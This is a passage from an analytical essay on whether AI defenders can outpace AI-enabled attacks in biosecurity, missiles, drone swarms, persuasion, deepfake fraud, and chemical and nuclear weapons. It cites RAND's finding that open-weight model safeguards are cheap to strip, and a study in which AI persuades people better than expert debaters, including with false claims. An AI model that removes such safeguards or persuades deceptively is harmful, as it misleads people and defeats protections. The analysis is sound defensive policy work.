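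The table shows how much of each defence a government could complete within a buffer if it started when the buffer began and worked at a steady pace. The building times are rough assumptions. The last column shows a six-month buffer extended by two years, as might happen if restrictions on the capability succeeded.

| Defence | Assumed building time | Complete after 6 months | Complete after 2.5 years |
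|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to well-maintained software | 1 month | 100% | 100% |
| Respirators for essential workers | 2 years | 25% | 100% |
| Early-warning network | 3 years | 17% | 83% |
| Clean air in most public buildings | 10 years | 5% | 25% |

On these assumptions, a buffer of a few months is enough for software but far too short for any of the biological defences. Extra time makes the greatest difference to projects that take two or three years. Clean-air projects would be mostly unfinished with or without it, so governments would have to begin them long before any model posed the threat. Cleaner air and better surveillance also help against natural diseases, so governments can justify starting early without a forecast about AI.

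Leicht and Phillips-Robins also expect unprepared governments to overreact. In June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions by the end of the month. If officials have no defences when a model with dangerous biological abilities appears, another sudden ban may be their only option.

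### RAND's nine measures

RAND (2026) published a strategy in August that combines nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. It concentrates on the worst cases, events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, as lead author Steph Guerra's interview in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) explains. The measures fall into four groups:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, through means such as safeguards for open-weight models and managed access for vetted users.
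- One expands the screening of biological materials and the customers who buy them.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- Three deter attacks through early warning, attribution (finding out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks.

RAND chose several layers because attackers differ. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, but a state weapons programme can usually get around such barriers. Deterrence might work better against a state. In a simple model, an attack is worthwhile only if:

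$$pV > C + qL$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of success to the attacker, $C$ the cost of the attack, $q$ the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and $L$ the loss from retaliation. Suppose $V$ is 100, $C$ is 10 and $L$ is 200. With a 90 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of being identified, the attacker's expected gain is 90 and the expected cost is 50, so the attack is worthwhile. If better defences cut the chance of success to 50 per cent and better forensics raise the chance of identification to 30 per cent, the expected gain falls to 50 and the expected cost rises to 70, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

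Deterrence does little to stop somebody who wants to kill at random and doesn't expect to survive, because $L$ is close to zero for that person. RAND's strategy has to rely on the barriers and on detection against such attackers.

Detection may work better when organisations combine what they know. An attacker might ask several AI models for help and buy materials from separate suppliers, and each request might look harmless on its own. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reproduces the report's main findings, says that combining this information requires a central sharing system that no single organisation can provide.

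Safeguards for open-weight models look like the weakest layer. Guerra's team found that the open-weight models it tested were about as capable as frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says it is unclear whether developers will ever be able to make tamper-resistant safeguards. Controlling sensitive biological data may be more practical. Restricting it could slow medical research, so Guerra proposes tiered access that reserves the most dangerous datasets for legitimate scientists, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*.

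RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. As announced, the nine measures include no programme to clean indoor air or store masks, although a rapid response could use both. The strategy is therefore stronger on discouraging or catching attackers before a release than on protecting people who are already breathing the pathogen.

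### Giving defenders better models

AI developers can help by giving defenders early or free access to their models, much as Anthropic did for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). The programme gives approved developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences research model, to work on tools for tasks such as disease surveillance and epidemic modelling. OpenAI also gives access to selected American and allied government bodies.

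OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the first partners. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing DNA screening that checks sequences by their function, which should help detect redesigned toxins that no longer resemble known ones. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plan to use the model to help design medical countermeasures. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, received access for its work on the 100 Days Mission, including work on the Ebola outbreak.

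Screening is an installed defence that AI can improve directly, because a supplier can update its software quickly. AI helps less with vaccines, because most of the delay comes after the design stage, as it did in the Bundibugyo outbreak.

OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, which says that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public-health services. The plan mentions metagenomic sequencing, respiratory protection and clean-air technology as areas where AI might help, but gives no figures for how much faster AI could get any of them into use. OpenAI sells the model, so independent results from the partners would be better evidence than its plans. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has also called for American investment in AI for surveillance, diagnostics, attribution and DNA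 screening, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*.

### What to do when the buffer is too short

If the defences take years to build and the buffer lasts months, governments can try to lengthen the buffer by restricting the capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown would consider limiting the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers. Such limits have to begin before anyone publishes a model with the capability.

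In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further and seek to keep catastrophic capabilities away from rogue actors permanently. Toner summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. They argue that there are many potential attackers and that a single one could do great damage with an agent that copies itself.

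Toner agrees that AI could make such attacks much easier and that somebody would attempt them, but she thinks restricting AI indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. Reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power over time, so authorities trying to keep people below that level would have to control ever smaller computers. This objection is stronger in biology, where some design models already need so little compute that tracking large clusters would miss them.

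In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that restricting access to AI models can give defenders a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and would acquire lasting power over what people may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that haven't yet happened, burdens people who didn't cause them or bypasses normal democratic procedures. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

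They point to earlier American attempts to control dangerous information. The first draft of a 1995 bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The government also restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of secure banking and commerce. They add that a defence built on restriction can fail all at once, for example if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models.

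Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for relying on resilience comes from software. For years, anyone could download automated tools that find flaws faster than any human, and defenders gained at least as much from them as attackers did because they knew their own systems better. Defenders have no such parity once a released pathogen has infected people. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan rely mainly on steps before release, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These steps are also restrictions, but on materials instead of AI.

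A supporter of restriction can also answer that even a temporary delay is valuable. In the building-time example, two extra years would be enough to complete the stock of respirators and most of the early-warning network. But the delay achieves little if nobody uses it to build defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Such investment requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while one official can impose a ban. They see this as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking, but it is also a reason to doubt that the defences will be ready in time.

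Toner accepts that adaptation may not always be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She supports limited measures that delay wide availability, and says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. So she disagrees with them mostly about how long restrictions should last and how far they should reach. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are an exception because they want permanent restrictions.

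For biology, temporarily limiting access to the most dangerous models and data while building defences looks more promising than doing either alone. The limits could end on a set date or once protection reaches a set level. They wouldn't stop someone who already has a capable model, but that person would still have to get past suppliers' checks, and the population would be better protected.

### Defences that provoke or divert

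Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that people speed up technologies that favour defence. He calls this approach "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for "defensive", and his examples include air filtering and ultraviolet light. Such tools protect everyone without an authority having to decide who can be trusted with AI. In 2025, he also suggested that governments prepare the means to buy time in an emergency by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

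A country's neighbours might see a large national programme of protection as preparation for an attack, because a country whose population is safe from a pathogen has less to fear from releasing it. In the earlier story, Countryland's walls freed Stateground to use biological weapons. Sharing the equipment and designs would answer much of this concern, since a country gains no freedom to attack neighbours who have the same protection. Clean air is also easier to explain than a secret vaccine, because it reduces influenza and tuberculosis every year.

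Defences can also divert an attack. If one country cleans the air in its public buildings, an attacker may choose a less protected country or an agent that spreads by another route. A fast-spreading infection that begins abroad would probably reach the protected country anyway, so wealthy governments have a selfish reason to pay for defences elsewhere. Changing the route may weaken the attack more than changing the country, because diseases that spread by close contact or contaminated water usually move through a modern city more slowly than the fastest airborne ones, which gives the defender more time.

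## Missiles, drones, persuasion, fraud, chemical and nuclear weapons

A bank that repairs its software promptly can use better AI to keep intruders out, but better AI can't do much for a country where a fast-spreading pathogen is already loose. Many other attacks fall between these two, and the lead test is less clear-cut for them because better AI removes only part of the danger.

### Missiles

Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that defends itself only with interceptor missiles. Each path a missile could take to the ship is a point on the attack surface, and the ship covers a path by putting an interceptor on it. Of their four conditions, they doubt only that defensive saturation would hold. Saturation would require a virtual wall of interceptors around the ship, and even with an unlimited supply, the interceptors would get in each other's way or destroy one another.

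They illustrate the result with a standard model in which $A$ missiles face $D$ interceptors, spread evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability $P$, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability $Q$:

$$E[S] = QA(1-P)^{D/A}$$

Suppose each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance ($P$) of stopping a missile, each missile that gets through has a 50 per cent chance ($Q$) of hitting the ship, and the ship fires two interceptors at every missile. On average, 0.8 of 10 missiles will hit the ship, and eight of 100 will. The attacker therefore keeps gaining when both sides grow at the same rate, whereas in the search for software flaws the defender eventually catches up.

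Better defensive AI might track missiles more accurately and so raise $P$. If $P$ rises to 90 per cent, the 100 missiles score 0.5 hits instead of eight. But if each interceptor can destroy only one missile, even perfect accuracy leaves:

$$E[S] = Q \times \max(0,\ A - D)$$

If 100 missiles are fired at a ship defended by 60 perfect interceptors, 40 get past and about 20 hit the ship. Missile defence therefore passes the lead test only if the defender has enough interceptors, which are installed defences that a factory has to build in advance.

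Recent wars show how much the supply of interceptors matters. In June 2025, Israel and the United States tried to stop 322 Iranian ballistic missiles and intercepted 273, or 85 per cent, according to The New York Times' *Israel Facing Prospect of War With a Depleted Missile Defense*. In 12 days, the United States used between 20 and 50 per cent of its interceptors for THAAD, one of its main defences against ballistic missiles.

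A longer war with Iran began in February 2026. In March, Fox News' *More Than 90% of Iranian Missiles Intercepted* reported a count by JINSA, a Washington research organisation, that put the combined interception rate for missiles and drones at over 90 per cent. But the American stock of Patriot interceptors fell from an estimated 2,330 to 1,030 by the April ceasefire, according to AP's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026). By July it was below 1,000, and Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, saw no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD. Firing fewer interceptors at each missile saves stock but raises the chance that the missile gets through. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates that rebuilding the stocks of seven important American munitions will take one to four years.

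Ukraine has already run short of interceptors. It used to intercept about a third of the ballistic missiles in large Russian raids, but on the night of 5 July 2026 it stopped none of 29 ballistic and other high-speed missiles (*Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, The Straits Times). From September to late November, it stopped 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, about 8 per cent, as The New Voice of Ukraine (2026) reported in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. An outside research group estimated the total because Ukraine's air force doesn't publish it.

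These figures don't cleanly test Garfinkel and Dafoe's claim about both sides growing together, because Russia was firing more missiles per raid while Ukraine waited for deliveries that Washington had delayed. They support the simpler point that a defence without interceptors fails however well it aims. A Bloomberg analysis reported by The Straits Times found that Ukraine's interception rates improved around the times its president announced new Patriot deliveries.

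Cost makes the shortage hard to fix. In *Running Twice as Fast to Stand Still*, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann (2026) estimates that defending against a ballistic missile costs at least ten times as much as the missile, because each interceptor costs more than its target and the defender often needs two or more. Better AI could lower that ratio. Two interceptors that each work 60 per cent of the time stop 84 per cent of missiles, so one interceptor that works 84 per cent of the time would protect as well at half the cost. But defence would still cost at least five times as much as the missile, which favours the attacker. Hoffmann says governments could deter attacks by threatening a counterstrike, develop much cheaper interceptors, or do both, though such interceptors are still unproven.

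### Drone swarms

Defensive drones, unlike missile interceptors, might each be able to stop more than one attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that they could coordinate closely, hover in a fixed area and fight several attackers one after another. If each could stop three, 100 could stop 300 attackers. Saturation is therefore more plausible for drones than for missiles, but they call a swing towards defence "far from certain". The prediction also assumes that drones are the main defence against other drones, so it matters less if guns or similar weapons stop most of the attackers.

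When the paper appeared in 2019, attacks by large swarms were speculative. Russia now launches thousands of drones a month at Ukraine. The table gives the share of long-range drones that Ukraine says it stopped. The figures come from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs in first ten days* and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

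| Period in 2026 | Conventional drones | Jet-powered drones |
|---|---|---|
| October | 89% | 66% |
| 1–10 November | 91% | 83% |
| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% |

All of these figures come from Ukraine's military, and November's figures for conventional drones include decoys, so they aren't strictly comparable with October's. Closer to the front, the military claimed to have shot down 7,225 of 7,947 short-range attack drones in a week, also 91 per cent. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) warns that a week is too short to judge by. Even at that rate, about 720 drones got through, and the cheaper of the two models cost around $1,500.

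Ukraine is far better at stopping drones than ballistic missiles. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument but only weakly supports it, because drones are also slower and Ukraine has more ways to stop them. It uses aircraft, missiles, jamming, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones together, so nobody has yet seen one swarm defend against another.

Russia has responded to these defences with jet-powered drones. Ukrainian crews told the BBC that some have become too fast for their interceptor drones (UA.News, *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones*, 2026). Better software can choose a better course for an interceptor, but catching a faster drone from behind requires a faster interceptor.

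Cheap drones can also use up defences needed against more dangerous weapons. Russia sends swarms of drones and cruise missiles ahead of its ballistic missiles to saturate the defences and distract radar operators. Fox News reported a JINSA estimate that Bahrain may have fired up to 87 per cent of its Patriot missiles by March in the war with Iran. A defender's AI could help by choosing which targets to fire expensive interceptors at. That should make a compute lead more useful against drones than against ballistic missiles, but this is a judgement, because none of these reports compares defences that have better AI with those that have worse.

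### Persuasion

When an attacker uses AI to change people's minds, the result depends on how persuasive the AI is, how many people it reaches and what else they hear. The attacker doesn't have to cross a clear threshold to have some effect.

The best evidence on AI's own ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

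The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent another eight hours training against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

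In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. AI's effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months, and its effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Participants were also paid to have conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which most voters would not sit through with a stranger.

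Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people and did not test whether another AI could protect them. A defender could offer everyone a more capable AI that checks claims and supplies the other side of the argument. Suppose a share $w$ of the audience uses it, and it removes a share $r$ of the attacker's effect on each of them. If the attacker's effect on an unprotected listener is $E$, the average effect is:

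$$E(1 - wr)$$

If persuasion has an effect of 12.9 points and a fifth of the audience uses the defender's AI, an AI that removes half the effect for its users lowers the average to 11.6 points, and one that removes all of it lowers the average to 10.3. Better AI doesn't help listeners who never consult it, so persuasion fails the lead test for them, to the extent that the effect is harmful at all.

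The defender can reach such people in other ways. A social media company could use AI to find and remove automated accounts. Having better AI than the attacker's would help with this, though it would mean some loss of privacy. The company could also limit how fast accounts send long messages. In the experiments this removed the AI's advantage over the best humans, but an attacker could still run thousands of AI debaters that never tire. Labeling messages as AI-generated looks less promising, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that it didn't make them less persuasive.

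An election is closer to a relative contest, because rival campaigns try to reach the same voters. If both have good AI, their efforts may partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the AI could then influence the result by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for.

The harm also depends on how many voters an attacker can reach. If an attacker holds one such conversation with 5 per cent of voters and moves each by a lasting 1.9 points, the average shift across all voters is about 0.1 points. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that.

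### Fraud and fabricated media

A fraudster only has to pass for someone the victim trusts. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call in which criminals faked the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

Detection software can look for traces that an AI generator leaves in a recording. Its success depends on how good it is relative to the generator, because better detectors find fainter traces, while generators improve at removing them. An attacker who can run the detector may also discard the fakes it catches.

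The contest has a limit, however. Let $\delta$ measure how much fakes differ statistically from genuine recordings, from 0 if they follow exactly the same pattern to 1 if they never overlap. If half of all recordings are fake, the best possible detector that examines only the recording is right this often:

$$\frac{1 + \delta}{2}$$

The best detector is right 95 per cent of the time when $\delta$ is 0.9, but only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, when $\delta$ is 0.1. Once generators are good enough, a lead in detecting fakes from the recording alone barely helps the defender, and the attack becomes an absolute-capability one. A bank can still examine where the money is going and how the customer usually behaves, so AI could help to stop the $1.5 million transfer that Anthropic described.

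A camera or publisher can prove a file's origin by attaching a digital signature, a code computed from the file and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and changing the file invalidates it. Even a perfect fake fails the check because its maker doesn't have the key. C2PA, a technical standard that several camera makers and software companies support, works this way.

A signature shows who signed a file, but a dishonest person can sign a misleading one. An attacker might also steal the signing key, so the defender still has to prevent cyber intrusions. Most genuine recordings have no signature, so people can't safely assume an unsigned recording is fake.

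A telephone call may be enough to stop payment fraud. A company can require staff to ring the person who asked for the money, using a number already on file. This works however convincing the fake is, because the attacker doesn't control the telephone that rings. The check fails if the attacker has taken over that number or if staff skip the call. If an employee skips it 5 per cent of the time, 20 fraudulent requests have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one past. If two employees must each make the call, and each skip it 5 per cent of the time independently, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The defence depends mostly on habit, so a small firm with mediocre AI can adopt it as easily as a large one.

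### Chemical agents

Chemical weapons have a fixed threshold like pathogens do, because the attacker has to make enough of an agent and deliver it to people. But a chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so $R = 0$ in the earlier formula for outbreaks that die out, $N/(1-R)$, and the number of victims stays at the $N$ people exposed. To harm ten times as many people, the attacker needs roughly ten times as much material or a much better way to deliver it.

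The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant. Its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but the harm stopped growing once people had left the contaminated trains and stations.

Better AI might detect a chemical attack sooner from sensors and emergency calls, direct people away and help hospitals identify the agent. This would save lives, but it can't undo an exposure that kills within minutes. Whether a chemical attack passes the lead test depends on how much harm counts as tolerable. A lead could probably help keep most attacks well short of a national catastrophe, but it couldn't prevent deaths close to the release.

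The main protection comes earlier, from controls on the necessary materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, requires member states to declare certain chemicals and gives inspectors access to plants. There is little evidence about how much AI helps attackers or defenders. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, say that AI can improve detection and crisis response but can also enable more sophisticated weapons. Their paper draws on five expert workshops and sets out research questions, but it doesn't measure either effect.

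### Nuclear weapons

In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that having more atomic bombs than an enemy means little once each side can destroy the other. If 2,000 bombs are enough to wreck a country's economy, an enemy with 2,000 is nearly as dangerous as one with 6,000.

A defender with more compute has the same difficulty. If an enemy launched 200 nuclear missiles with one warhead each, 30 would get through at the 85 per cent interception rate of June 2025, and ten would at 95 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, the chance of stopping all 200 is about 13 per cent if each interception is independent. Ukraine can survive one drone in ten getting through, but no country could tolerate that rate for nuclear warheads. A nuclear attack can therefore fail the lead test even when defensive AI works well.

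Brodie's argument holds only if enough weapons survive a surprise attack to strike back. Very good AI might find submarines and mobile launchers that are now hard to locate, and the side with the lead in AI could then hope to destroy the other's weapons before they were launched. Such a lead would help an attacker at least as much as a defender. It could also endanger both sides, since a government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. Hersman and colleagues list AI's effect on strategic stability among the problems that need more study.

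The main obstacle for a country or group without nuclear weapons is getting the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that other countries may notice. Knowledge has long been a smaller obstacle. In an American government experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from public information. AI could help with engineering and with running a plant, but it can't supply the uranium. The amount of uranium a bomb needs also isn't falling every year, as it does in the frightening world Toner imagines.

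A government with better AI may find a secret weapons plant sooner, for example by comparing satellite images with trade records. But inspectors still need access to the site, and governments have to agree on how to respond.

### The cases compared

The table lists these cases alongside the cyber and biological ones, roughly in order of how much a compute lead helps. The order, the value of a lead and the strength of the evidence are judgements.

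| Attack | What success depends on | What a compute lead buys | What else is needed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, promptly patched systems | Finding a new flaw first, or avoiding detection | A great deal: earlier repairs and better detection | Engineers who can keep up with the reports | Fairly strong, but much of it comes from AI developers |
| Drone swarms | Number, speed and cost of drones compared with the defences | Much: better aim and allocation of weapons | Fast, cheap interceptors in large numbers | Moderate on interception, weak on AI |
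| Fraud and fabricated media | Passing for someone the victim trusts | Better detection, until fakes match real recordings | Signatures, call-backs and second approvers | Strong in principle for signatures, weak on how long detection will work |
| Ballistic missiles | Getting past interceptors or outnumbering them | More missiles stopped per interceptor | Larger stocks, cheaper interceptors or deterrence | Strong on shortages, weak on AI |
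| Chemical agents | Making and delivering enough material | Faster warning and treatment | Controls on materials and protective equipment | Weak on AI |
| Persuasion | Skill, reach and what else the listener hears | Little for people who never consult the defender's AI | Action by platforms and rival sources of information | Strong for AI against people, almost none for AI against AI |
| Nuclear weapons, new actors | Obtaining uranium or plutonium | Earlier discovery of secret plants | Inspections and control of materials | Strong on materials, weak on AI |
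| Pathogen release, fast-spreading | Releasing a dangerous agent that spreads faster than the response | Faster design, and limited help with the rest of the response | Screening before release, then clean air, masks and vaccines | Strong on slow vaccines, moderate on future speed-ups |
| Nuclear weapons, existing arsenals | Having enough warheads that survive a first strike | Very little protection, and possibly less stability | Deterrence and arms control | Strong as an argument, largely untested for AI |
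| Intrusion, unpatched systems | Being able to use a known flaw | Almost nothing if nobody applies it to those systems | Updates, replacement or disconnection | Strong |
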